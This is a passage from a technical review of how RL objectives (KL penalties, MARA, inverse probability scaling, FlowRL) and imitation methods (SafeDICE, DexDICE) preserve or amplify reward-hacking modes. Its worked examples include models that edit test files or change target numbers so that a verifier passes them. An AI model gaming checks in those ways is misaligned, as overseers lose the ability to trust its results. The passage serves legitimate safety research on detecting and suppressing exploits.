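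Their reference also differs from the one in the coding example, because it contains responses from before the model learned to hack. If a scheme fitted a Gaussian to mode A alone, E would be 10 standard deviations away and B would be 4. Miao and colleagues flag anything with a probability below about 0.01 under the Gaussian, so they would flag B as well as E. A narrow reference can therefore exclude exploits but also exclude honest solutions that it doesn't contain.

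### A reward built on one centre

*Silence the Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) bases the entire reward on a single centre and uses no verifier. The model answers each question eight times, and the method takes the model's internal state at the last token of each answer. It scales these eight vectors to the same length and averages them to get an initial centre. It then recomputes the centre repeatedly, five times in the experiments, giving each answer less weight the further it lies from the current centre. Each answer's reward is its closeness to the final centre, rescaled so that the nearest answer gets 1 and the furthest gets 0.

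The justification is that correct answers cluster. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to a question from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and used GPT-4o to grade them. The 913 correct answers lay at a mean distance of 0.249 from the centre, and the 34 incorrect ones at 1.029, about four times as far. The paper doesn't account for the other 53, but it describes answers scoring above 0.7 as correct and below 0.3 as incorrect, so these probably scored in between. Leaving them out may make the two groups look further apart than they are.

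Because 91% of the answers were correct, almost any average would fall among the correct ones. Correct answers to a word problem also end in the same number, so the state at the last token may mainly reflect agreement on the result. If most answers shared an exploit, the centre would probably be near the answers that used it.

The method worked well as a training signal. On GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with it reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 79.9% when trained with an exact answer check and 72.1% with GPT-4o as judge. The comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, is harder to interpret. When trained with the exact check, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored lower (42.1%) than the 0.6-billion one (55.6%), which suggests a problem with that baseline.

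Zhang and colleagues did not test whether different correct methods form separate clusters, or what happens when a check is exploitable. One of their training sets included some programming problems, but they report only overall accuracy for that set. They tried a version with two clusters, which scored between 2.4 and 3.8 percentage points lower on GSM8K, but those clusters were meant to separate good answers from bad ones, so the result is weak evidence about a reward with several good modes.

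The A/B/E example suggests what might happen when the same update is applied to ten programs in the usual proportions, along the single axis and without scaling the vectors. In the original layout, the centre moves from 2.2 to about 0.8, close to A, and the rewards are 1 for A, 0.71 for B and 0 for E. In the swapped layout, the centre settles near 0.7, and the rewards are 1 for A, 0.69 for the exploit and 0 for the legitimate alternative. The update fixes the problem of a centre that lies between modes by moving the centre close to the majority mode, but it then ranks everything else by resemblance to that mode.

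In the original layout the group's average reward is 0.81, so GRPO, which favours above-average answers, would discourage B even though B is correct. In the swapped layout the average is 0.67, so training would slightly encourage the exploit. Because rewards are rescaled within each group, some answer always gets 0. If all the programs in a group were correct and only one used method B, that program would get 0.

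### What extra components change

Moving from one centre to best match raises B's score from 0.36 to 1 in the swapped layout, where E already scored 0.99. In that layout, the extra components protect B, the legitimate alternative, and barely raise the score of E, the exploit. In the original layout, B gains little and E rises from 0.06 to 1. Someone who doesn't know which cluster is the exploit can't tell whether the extra components mainly help the legitimate alternative or the exploit.

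One compromise is to use best match but drop any component below a minimum weight. A 5% cutoff would remove the exploits from Khalifa and colleagues' demonstrations. But on the hardest train problems, the same cutoff would remove GPT-5 nano's genuine rules, which made up about 4% of its answers, and keep the lists.

Adding components can't separate behaviours that the features don't distinguish, such as the simulated claw's fake grasps and real ones seen from the same camera. Learning better features may help, but the training method can also push modes together. Wang trained the same network on ten clusters, first with a single Gaussian as the target shape for its internal features and then with a mixture. The ratio of the smallest distance between clusters to their width was 1.1 with the single Gaussian and 5.0 with the mixture.

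Using several components does make it possible to remove an exploit once someone has identified it. Suppose an auditor deletes every example of E from the swapped layout and the scheme refits its reference. With a single centre, the mean moves only from 3.4 to 3.3, because A and B still lie on either side of it, and E still scores 0.99. With best match, the remaining components are at 0 and 10, and E's score falls from 1 to about 0.0003 while A and B keep full credit.

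The auditor still has to know which component to delete, but the fitting procedure provides only each component's position, spread and weight. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) clustered a coding model's internal states without labels. Some clusters corresponded to reward hacking, but a separate language model had to read excerpts of the text to name them.

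## Imitating demonstrations that contain several modes

The safety case for keeping modes separate is strongest when a policy learns directly from demonstrations. Averaging several modes in a reward gives some solutions the wrong score, but a policy that averages them in imitation will take the average action, even if no demonstrator would.

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, give the example of drivers who have to avoid a tree. Half pass it on the left and half on the right. The policy can choose only one path, with a fixed amount of random variation around it. Behavioural cloning then picks the path that minimises the average squared distance from the demonstrations. If the drivers pass 2 metres to either side of the trunk, a path at position x has an average squared distance of

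½(x − 2)² + ½(x + 2)² = x² + 4,

which is smallest at x = 0, where the tree is. Every demonstration was safe, but the policy crashes.

This also happens in experiments. Datres and colleagues built four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid routes each, and a policy that predicted a single path never succeeded on any of them. They then trained a surgical robot to grasp tissue on either side of a sensitive area, using 45 demonstrations for each side. The policy that averaged the two sides succeeded in 0% of trials, while another that had settled on one side during training succeeded in 85%.

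Tasks whose demonstrations contain several modes may be less common than the attention to them suggests. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes per situation in the demonstrations from five standard robot simulation benchmarks, and the highest average was about 1.2. Policies that predict a single action remained competitive on these benchmarks.

### Forward and reverse KL

Whether a policy averages modes or chooses between them depends partly on how training measures its distance from the demonstrations. Let p(x) be the probability that the demonstrators do x, and q(x) the probability that the policy does. KL divergence can run in either direction:

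- Forward KL: D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) ÷ q(x))
- Reverse KL: D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x) ÷ p(x))

Forward KL weights each behaviour by how often the demonstrators do it. It is infinite if the policy never does something they do, but it does not directly penalise the policy for doing things they never do. Reverse KL weights each behaviour by how often the policy does it, so the penalty for leaving out a demonstrated mode is finite, but the penalty for doing something no demonstrator does is infinite.

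Ke and colleagues tested this with three actions. The expert chooses a and b equally often and never chooses c. The learner may always choose a, always choose b, or use a policy M that mixes all three actions. If M chooses a 10% of the time, b 10% and c 80%, the divergences are:

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | Infinite | 0.69 |
| M | 1.61 | Infinite |

Minimising forward KL selects M, which mostly chooses c, an action the expert avoids. Minimising reverse KL selects a or b. Ke and colleagues also found this pattern, except when M rarely chose c.

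None of the three policies matches the expert. If the learner could choose a and b half the time each, forward and reverse KL would both be zero, and the same policy would be best under either. When the policy is too simple to match the demonstrations, forward KL covers every mode and reverse KL tends to settle on one. Training that gets stuck can have a similar effect.

### When one mode is enough

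Ke and colleagues argue that a policy often needs only one of the demonstrated modes. A car that always passes a tree on the left already avoids hitting it, and learning to pass on the right as well takes extra effort without making the car safer.

Ke and colleagues use this argument to compare existing imitation methods. Behavioural cloning minimises forward KL. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the policy for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. This minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average. This divergence stays finite even when one distribution leaves out part of the other, so a policy trained with GAIL may blend modes or imitate only one. They also link DAgger, in which the expert says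 what to do in situations the policy reaches, to a third measure, total variation.

Ke and colleagues checked every possible policy in a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square. The best policy under reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes, while the best policies under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon blended the routes. They found the same difference when they trained policies by gradient descent.

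The evidence from larger tasks is weaker. Ke and colleagues also tested simulated robots, but the demonstrations came from a trained policy and had only one mode. Their reverse-KL method beat GAIL on three of the six robots and roughly matched it on the others, and both methods needed some of the true reward mixed in to train reliably. *f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) learns which divergence to use during training. On a walking task, its policies earned 80–95% of the expert's reward, compared with 30–70% for GAIL and the reverse-KL method. Reverse KL is therefore not the best choice for every task, although these demonstrations probably had only one mode too.

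Ke and colleagues recommend settling on one mode "when the dominant mode is desirable". That condition may not hold when the demonstrations contain an exploit.

### Adding an illegal shortcut

Suppose that 45% of drivers pass the tree on the left, 45% pass on the right, and 10% take an illegal shortcut 10 metres to the right of the tree. The average path is now 1 metre to the right of the trunk, and a car 2 metres wide would still hit it.

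A policy flexible enough to represent all three routes avoids the crash, but forward KL is then lowest when the policy copies the demonstrated proportions exactly. An accurate imitator therefore learns to take the illegal shortcut 10% of the time. Reducing the shortcut to 1% and splitting the rest equally between left and right would raise forward KL from 0 to 0.14, and removing the shortcut entirely would make forward KL infinite.

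The result is different for a reverse-KL learner that can represent only one mode. Suppose it copies a mode with weight w, and the modes do not overlap. Its reverse KL is then exactly −ln w, the upper bound Wang proved for mixtures, because each behaviour the policy produces is 1/w times as common as in the demonstrations. The same is true of a policy that keeps several modes in their original proportions, with w as their combined weight.

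| What the policy keeps | Combined weight | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Left only, or right only | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Shortcut only | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Left and right | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0 |

The shortcut is the worst choice for a one-mode learner, but training can still end there. Once the policy is close to the shortcut, the other routes have almost no effect on the slope of the divergence. The shortcut's weight adds a constant 2.30 to the divergence, which doesn't change the slope. Training therefore moves the policy towards the centre of the shortcut, just as it would if every driver used it.

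To switch to the right-hand route, the policy would have to pass through paths that nobody demonstrated. If each route has a standard deviation of half a metre and the policy keeps that spread, its reverse KL would rise from 2.30 to about 27 on the way. Ke and colleagues say that the mode a reverse-KL learner reaches depends on where it starts as well as on the mixture. This makes a policy that has already learned the exploit a bad starting point.

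With a good start, the shortcut loses only because it is rare, so an unusual but legal route with the same weight would lose too. A reverse-KL learner that copied GPT-5 nano's accepted answers to the hardest train problems would pay 0.04 for settling on the lists of labels and 3.2 for settling on the much rarer genuine rules. The last row of the table is also a warning, because a learner flexible enough to keep all three routes keeps the shortcut under reverse KL as well. (The KL penalty in RLVR usually runs in the reverse direction too, but there training adds it to a reward, which changes the outcome.)

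### Policies that keep modes apart

Several kinds of policy can represent more than one mode without averaging them. The simplest outputs a mixture over actions, picks one component at random and acts on it, so it goes left or right and never between the two.

Other policies use a latent variable, a hidden code that determines which mode the policy follows. InfoGAIL adds such a code to GAIL and trains the policy so that another network can infer the code from the policy's behaviour, which encourages different codes to produce different behaviour. Ke and colleagues object that learning a separate policy for every mode is very slow when there are many modes.

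Diffusion and flow policies start from random noise and transform it, step by step, into an action. Different starting noise can lead to different modes.

Datres and colleagues studied when these policies lose modes. In one common latent-variable design, an encoder compresses the demonstrated action into a code during training, and a decoder reconstructs the action from the code and the current situation. After training there is no demonstration to encode, so the policy draws a code at random from a distribution called the prior. Training therefore penalises codes that differ from the prior, with a weight β.

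The penalty discourages the code from carrying any information about the action. Telling K equally common modes apart takes at least ln K units of information, which is 0.69 for two modes and 1.39 for four. Datres and colleagues proved that the information in the code can be at most a constant divided by β. If β is too high, the encoder stops recording the mode and the decoder goes back to producing the average. Their success rates on two simulated tasks show how suddenly this can happen:

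| β | Two modes | Four modes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

ACT, a well-known method for training robots from demonstrations, uses 10 by default. Datres and colleagues conclude that this setting is likely to produce policies with a single mode.

Diffusion and flow policies have a different difficulty because they turn a continuous range of noise into actions. Noise that lies between the regions for two modes may produce an action between the modes. To avoid this, the policy's output has to change very sharply at the boundary between regions. The flow policy did this almost perfectly with two or four modes. With 16 modes, it could reach nearly every mode but succeeded less than half the time, and roughly half of the noise values that Datres and colleagues sampled between modes produced invalid paths.

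All the modes in these simulations were valid and equally common. A strong penalty might erase a shortcut that appears in 10% of demonstrations before it erases the main routes, but the experiments don't test that. Unless the penalty erases the shortcut, a policy that represents its demonstrations well will represent the shortcut well too.

Keeping modes separate makes it possible to choose between them later. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) describes a diffusion policy trained on equal numbers of successful paths through a wide gap and a narrow one. When the researchers added a little noise to the agent's position, the agent reached the goal in 59% of 1,000 attempts. Using a verifier to steer the same policy towards the wide gap raised this to 90%. Steering a policy away from an exploit would need a different verifier from the one that accepted the exploit.

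### Labelling the bad demonstrations

If someone can identify some bad demonstrations, training can use them directly. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the bad behaviour from the data. Maximising the policy's KL divergence from the bad behaviour is an obvious alternative, but it can make training unstable because that divergence has no upper limit.

They begin with a large unlabelled collection U, which mixes good behaviour G with bad behaviour B in unknown proportions, and a small labelled sample of B. Each letter stands for how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If α is the bad fraction, then

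U = (1 − α)G + αB, so G = (U − αB) ÷ (1 − α).

The method estimates α as the smallest value of U ÷ B across all behaviours, which is the largest multiple of B that it can subtract from U without making any frequency negative. In the driving example, B consists entirely of the shortcut, which makes up 10% of U, so α is 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 × B removes the shortcut and leaves an even split between left and right. This works only if the bad policy does at least one thing that the good policy almost never does.

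Jang and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks with safety limits. Their good and bad demonstrations earned almost the same reward (about 940 each on the Walker task) but differed in how often they broke the limits. This makes the tests relevant to exploits, which also earn full reward. The table gives the share of runs that violated the limits. The last column shows a method that was given the true reward and safety cost of every step.

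| Task | Labelled bad runs | Unlabelled runs | Cloning everything | SafeDICE | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 80 | 5,000 | 48% | 34% | 6% |
| Walker | 10 | 2,000 | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| Quadruped | 50 | 2,000 | 38% | 24% | 16% |

SafeDICE kept nearly all of the task reward in all three environments. Ten labels were enough to eliminate violations on Walker, but many remained on Cartpole that the fully labelled method avoided.

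Unlabelled bad behaviour is a more serious problem. Suppose half of the illegal drivers cut across a pavement and half across a petrol station, but the labelled sample includes only the pavement route. SafeDICE would estimate α as 0.05 and remove the pavement route, but the petrol station route's share would rise from 5% to 5.3%. This matters for models like those in *Countdown-Code*, which had at least two ways of cheating.

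Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, use small labelled sets of both good and bad demonstrations along with a large unlabelled one. They minimise

D(q‖G) − α D(q‖B),

where α is now a weight that the researcher chooses. They proved that the problem stays convex, and therefore much easier to solve, as long as α is at most 1. They report that the method beat earlier ones on standard benchmarks.

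This objective can penalise good behaviour that also appears in bad demonstrations. Suppose the good drivers split evenly between left and right, but the bad set has twice as many right-hand passes as left-hand ones, because many drivers pass the tree on the right before taking the shortcut. With α at 0.5, and ignoring the limits on how a car can move, the best policy goes left 67% of the time. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) makes a similar objection to methods that treat every step of a failed run as bad, and proposes penalising only the points where the run went wrong.

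Bad behaviour is easiest to label when it fails visibly. *Failing Forward* (2026) uses a robot's own failed attempts as examples to avoid, and *CARF* (2026) pushes a policy away from attempts that looked close to success but failed. Someone has to find a successful exploit before it can be added to these examples. *SafeMIL* (2025) also needs a few labelled bad runs alongside many unlabelled ones.

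### Labelling the safe demonstrations instead

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) learns from two labelled sets of demonstrations, so it doesn't need a list of every kind of bad behaviour. One set is high-performing but may be unsafe, and the other is safe but may be slow. The method minimises the reverse KL from the high-performing set, but allows only behaviour that also occurs in the safe set, however rarely.

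In the driving example, the high-performing set would contain all three routes, and the safe set would contain only the left and right routes. DexDICE would drop the shortcut and split the policy evenly between the other two. The petrol station route would disappear as well, without anyone having to label it.

With ten demonstrations of each kind per task, plus a large unlabelled collection, DexDICE stayed within the safety limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks. A variant of an older method that pulled the policy towards the safe demonstrations stayed within it on 32, but often performed worse as a result. The variant had the highest reward among the safe methods on 9 tasks, compared with 19 for DexDICE.

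Seo and colleagues also trained a real mobile robot to drive round obstacles. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, in about 17 seconds on average, and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy that cloned only the safe demonstrations succeeded eight times and took 36 seconds. The proof that DexDICE's policy never enters the unsafe region applies to an idealised version, because the policy they train gives some probability to every action.

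This approach wrongly treats unfamiliar good behaviour as unsafe. If all ten safe drivers happened to pass the tree on the left, DexDICE would rule out the right-hand route along with the shortcut, whereas SafeDICE would keep the right-hand route. This is more likely when there are few safe demonstrations. With only two, DexDICE performed poorly because it couldn't reliably estimate which behaviour was safe.

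## What share of each mode the training objective asks for

When a policy learns from demonstrations, the demonstrations determine how common each mode should be. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 does not set these proportions. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that plain reward maximisation does not distinguish between policies that always pass. The proportions have to come from another part of the objective, usually the KL penalty.

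### The optimum under a KL penalty

With π_ref standing for the reference policy, the usual objective with a reverse-KL penalty is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)).

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this kind of training as updating a belief, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

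The relative odds of any two responses follow directly, because Z cancels:

π*(y₁) ÷ π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) ÷ π_ref(y₂)) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) ÷ β).

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is exp(0) = 1, and the odds are the same as in the reference policy.

This holds for every β. It also holds for whole modes, since a mode's probability is the sum of its responses' probabilities. Suppose that in the median-finding task the reference policy passes 20% of the time, with accepted responses split 60/30/10 between A, B and E. The optimum is then:

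| β | All accepted | Mode A | Mode B | Mode E | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 12% | 6% | 2% | 10% |
| 1 | 40% | 24% | 12% | 4% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 39% | 19% | 6% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 58% | 29% | 10% | 10% |

B persists alongside the more common algorithm, and E persists for the same reason. The exploit share of passing answers stays constant, but the overall exploit rate rises from 2% to nearly 10% because the model passes more often.

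*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) treats this inheritance as a defect. If one correct answer is a thousand times rarer than another correct answer in the reference policy, it remains so at the optimum, and lowering β doesn't change that. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response the reference policy can produce keeps some probability. Both arguments are mathematically correct, but that probability can be too small to matter.

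Inheritance describes the optimum, which training may not reach. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that, in theory, a model will inherit from its base model the outputs that a verifier wrongly passes, but finds that real training departs from this prediction.

### When the exploit earns slightly more

Equal rewards are a special case. Suppose a graded reward gives the exploit 1.0 and the honest solutions 0.9. At β = 0.1, the exponential factor multiplies the exploit's odds by e¹, or 2.72, and its share rises from 10% to 0.272 ÷ (0.272 + 0.9), about 23%. At β = 0.02, the factor is e⁵, or 148, and the share rises to about 94%.

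GX-Chen and colleagues also derived the optimal policy for a forward KL penalty, which is βπ_ref(y) ÷ (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with equal rewards again keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference policy. The next table shows the results of both formulas for a reference policy that produces only the three modes, in the usual proportions.

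| β | Exploit share, reverse KL | Exploit share, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 59% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 82% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 91% |

Forward KL only makes the takeover more gradual here, despite its reputation for covering every mode. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on β and how rewards compare with the reference probabilities, and much less on the direction of the KL.

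A rare exploit can overtake the honest solutions with only a small reward advantage. With reverse KL, an exploit with starting share s overtakes all the honest solutions combined once its reward advantage exceeds β ln((1 − s) ÷ s). At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, an exploit that starts at 10% needs an advantage of only 0.0022, and one that starts at 1.2%, as in Khalifa and colleagues' demonstrations, needs 0.0044.

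An exploit's advantage has to be reliable, because the objective uses each response's average reward. An exploit that earns 1.0 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise averages 0.9, so it has no advantage over honest solutions that always earn 0.9. A 0/1 verifier can create a reliable gap by accident. If the test server times out on one honest program in ten, while an edited test file always passes, honest programs average 0.9 and the exploit averages 1.0.

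A small but dependable penalty for tampering would be very effective. If the honest solutions earned 0.1 more than E, the exploit's share would fall to 4% at β = 0.1 and to less than 0.1% at β = 0.02. But unusual honest solutions are just as sensitive to small differences in reward. If B ran a little slower than A and earned 0.05 less, its odds relative to A at β = 0.02 would fall from 1:2 to about 1:24.

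GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two modes. One earned a reward of 0.75 and was common in the reference policy, while the other earned 1.0 and was rarer. The formula predicted that the rarer mode would become more likely than the other when β fell below about 0.132. In the simulation, this happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

### Why the model may not reach the optimum

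With a 0/1 reward, shrinking β brings π* closer to what Dymetman calls the filtered model. This is the reference policy with every rejected response removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to 1. In the example, it produces 60% A, 30% B and 10% E. It is closer to the reference policy than any other policy that always passes.

Training can't minimise the reverse KL to the filtered model directly, because it is infinite for any policy that ever produces a rejected response, as ordinary language models do. Training has to approach the filtered model by lowering β, which can go wrong if the policy can't represent the filtered model exactly. Dymetman considers this typical. A language model writes one token at a time, so repeating one accepted response is much easier than keeping thousands in proportion, which requires coordinated choices throughout each response.

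Dymetman compares two policies that a model can reach with the identity

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β(D(π′‖π_ref) − D(π‖π_ref)),

where μ is a policy's probability of passing. As β shrinks, any difference in μ eventually outweighs everything else.

A low β could favour an exploit. Suppose the best honest policy the model can reach uses A and B in their original proportions but fails 5% of the time, while editing the tests never fails. If the exploit is one stock edit, repeating it without error may well be easier than writing a correct program. The reference policy passes 20% of the time. The honest policy's divergence from it is 1.44, and that of the policy that always edits the tests is 3.91. At β = 0.1, the honest policy scores higher, by 0.81 to 0.61. Below about β = 0.02, the exploit scores higher, even though the reference policy used it only 2% of the time.

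Dymetman demonstrated the collapse in a model small enough to calculate exactly. It writes strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the verifier accepts a string if its first and last symbols match. The policy chooses the last symbol by looking only at the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the filtered model gives about half its probability to the other six accepted strings. At β = 0.1, the policy put 97% on 000 alone.

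Dymetman notes that the same kind of policy could have stayed much closer to the filtered model, and suggests training with other divergences. But for this model, covering every accepted answer meant failing most of the time. The policy with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model passed only 39% of the time, barely better than the 35% it started with.

### Giving every accepted response the same probability

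GX-Chen and colleagues' correction changes the reward so that the optimum no longer inherits the reference policy's preferences. They call it Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It takes a threshold τ for a good response and picks an anchor z, the good response that is most probable under the reference policy. Responses below the threshold keep their reward. Every response y above it receives

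r(z) + β(ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)).

The second term gives a bonus to responses that are improbable under the reference policy. Substituting the new reward into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so every good response has the same probability as the anchor.

The bonuses can be tiny. If each mode in the median task consisted of a single response and β were 0.01, the rewards would be 1.000 for A, 1.007 for B and 1.018 for E. These rewards would change the target from 60/30/10 to equal thirds. B's share would rise slightly, from 30% to 33%, while the share of E, the exploit, would more than triple.

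MARA has one advantage when the exploit earns 1.0 and the honest solutions earn 0.9, provided the threshold is 0.9 or lower. All three modes again get equal probability, so the exploit gets a third instead of dominating. With a threshold between 0.9 and 1.0, only the exploit would count as good.

MARA worked on a simple task in which a 3-billion-parameter model earned full reward for producing either 1 or 2 in the right format. With the ordinary objective, all but one run across several values of β ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually the one the base model already preferred. Training therefore did more than preserve the base model's original odds. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often.

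### Sampling in proportion to reward

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a policy that produces each outcome in proportion to its reward. Their target is

p_i = r_i ÷ Σ r_k,

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. It contains no reference policy, so it is unanchored. If each mode counts as one outcome and all three earn 1, the target is a third each, and the exploit moves from 10% to 33%.

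Inverse probability scaling divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome. Ordinary training weights an outcome's reward by how often the policy produces it, and the division cancels that weighting. The method holds the divisor fixed during each update, so the policy follows the gradient of Σ r_i ln p_i. This sum is highest when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards.

In practice, the method estimates the probabilities from the group of responses that GRPO samples for each prompt. Take a group of ten accepted programs in the usual proportions:

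| Mode | Programs in group | Original reward | Scaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 1.67 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3.33 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The average scaled reward is 3, so GRPO would discourage A, slightly encourage B and strongly encourage the exploit. Sinha and colleagues set a minimum for the estimated probability to avoid extreme rewards. They also describe a version with a KL penalty, whose target lies between the reference policy and the reward-proportional one. That puts E's share between 10% and 33%, depending on β.

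Their paper warns in its impact statement that "increased diversity can also preserve undesirable or low-quality modes if these are rewarded". If such a mode starts out rare, the method also makes it more common.

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) take another unanchored approach. For each group of sampled responses, they define a target in which a response's probability is proportional to exp(r ÷ α), where r is its reward and α is a constant. They add a term to GRPO that pulls the policy's relative probabilities towards this target. Responses with equal rewards should end up equally likely, however likely they were before. Because the term applies only to sampled responses, it can't boost an exploit until the model has produced one.

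### FlowRL and GFlowRL

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are also designed to sample in proportion to reward. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to language models. It starts from the target exp(b r(y)) ÷ Z, where a larger b favours high rewards more strongly. (The paper's symbol for b is β, but b acts like 1/β in the KL penalty.) This target is unanchored and would also give E a one-third share.

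The objective they actually train with is different. To keep training stable, they multiply the target by the reference policy, which makes it

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(b r(y)).

Zhu and colleagues present FlowRL as matching the full reward distribution instead of maximising reward. Its target is again the KL-penalised optimum, with β = 1/b, so it does not even out the modes. With equal rewards, their shares stay at 60/30/10.

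FlowRL complicates this by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which can magnify a small gap. If nine honest programs score 0.9 and one exploit scores 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.03 and the gap grows from 0.1 to 3.3. With b = 15, the value Zhu and colleagues use, the effect is the same as that of an unscaled gap of 0.1 at β = 0.002.

FlowRL also divides log-probabilities by the length of the response, so its exact target favours longer accepted responses. Suppose again that the reference policy passes 20% of the time. If honest programs are 50 tokens long and the exploit is 200 tokens long, because it also rewrites the test file, the exploit's share of the target rises from 10% to about 58%. Swapping those lengths reduces the exploit's share to about 3%.

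Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, simplify FlowRL by replacing its learned estimate of Z with an average over the sampled group. They state the same anchored target, π_ref(y) exp(b r(y)), and note that it is exact only without the length adjustment. They consider the adjustment mild because responses to reasoning tasks tend to have similar lengths. That seems reasonable for mathematics but less safe for exploits, which may be much shorter because they skip most of the work.

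Liu and colleagues also found that replacing FlowRL's learned estimate of Z with random noise raised its average mathematics score from 35.6% to 36.2%, so FlowRL's gains may not come from matching its target accurately.

The table summarises the targets. The last column assumes equal rewards, responses of equal length and one outcome per mode.

| Objective | Target among accepted responses | Anchored to the reference policy? | Exploit share |
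|---|---|---|---|
| KL-penalised reward | π_ref exp(r/β) | Yes | 10% |
| MARA | Equal for all above the threshold | Only below the threshold | 33% |
| Inverse probability scaling | r ÷ Σr | No | 33% |
| Li and colleagues' group target | exp(r/α) | No | 33% |
| FlowRL, initial formulation | exp(br) | No | 33% |
| FlowRL, as trained | π_ref exp(br) | Yes | 10% |
| GFlowRL | π_ref exp(br) | Yes | 10% |

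### What counts as one outcome

The 33% figure depends on treating each mode as one outcome. An unanchored target gives equal probability to outcomes with equal rewards, so a mode that contains more outcomes gets a larger share. The exploit's share can be almost anything:

| What counts as an outcome | A | B | E | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mode | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Each distinct program, if E is always the same edit | 60 | 30 | 1 | 1% |
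| Each mode, but with eight kinds of test-editing counted separately | 1 | 1 | 8 | 80% |
| Whether the function really returns the median | 1 (with B) | – | 1 | 50% |

An anchored target doesn't have this problem. Splitting E into eight versions also splits its 10% between them, and the total remains 10%.

Sinha and colleagues show why their method, inverse probability scaling, needs a sensible definition of an outcome. In a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. GRPO ended up going almost entirely to the destination with 35 paths, while inverse probability scaling, which treated each destination as an outcome, visited both about equally. If it had treated each path as an outcome, its target would have been to send 83% of visits to the destination with 35 paths.

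For language models, the natural unit to count is often the text of a response, and MARA works at this level. Exploits can then get a much larger share of the probability than real solutions. In *Countdown-Code*, a model that changes the target number can submit almost any valid arithmetic, whereas few expressions solve the original problem. Giving every accepted submission equal probability would therefore put most of the probability on exploits. An exploit that always overrides the check with the same line, and submits nothing else, would add very few distinct submissions.

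*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) extends inverse probability scaling to continuous outcomes, where exact repeats are rare. The method divides each reward by the number of similar responses in the group, counting closer ones more heavily. In a navigation task with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO always ended in one region, while this method gave each region a 24% to 26% share.

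The kernel width sets how close two responses must be to count as similar. Suppose six programs lie at A (0 on the line used earlier), three at B (4) and one at E (10). With a width of 1, B earns twice as much as A, and E earns six times as much as A. With a width of 4, A and B count as fairly similar, so B earns only 13% more than A, while E still earns 3.5 times as much as A. In this layout, a wide kernel removes most of the advantage for B, the legitimate alternative, but keeps most of it for E, the exploit.

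### Benchmark results and exploitable verifiers

These methods do improve performance on their intended tasks. HypoSpace is a benchmark of problems with several valid answers, and Sinha and colleagues measured how many of those answers each trained model could find:

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| 3D reconstruction | 32% | 27% | 90% |
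| Boolean programs | 10% | 11% | 61% |

FlowRL's weak results are to be expected, because its anchored target doesn't make rare answers more common relative to frequent ones.

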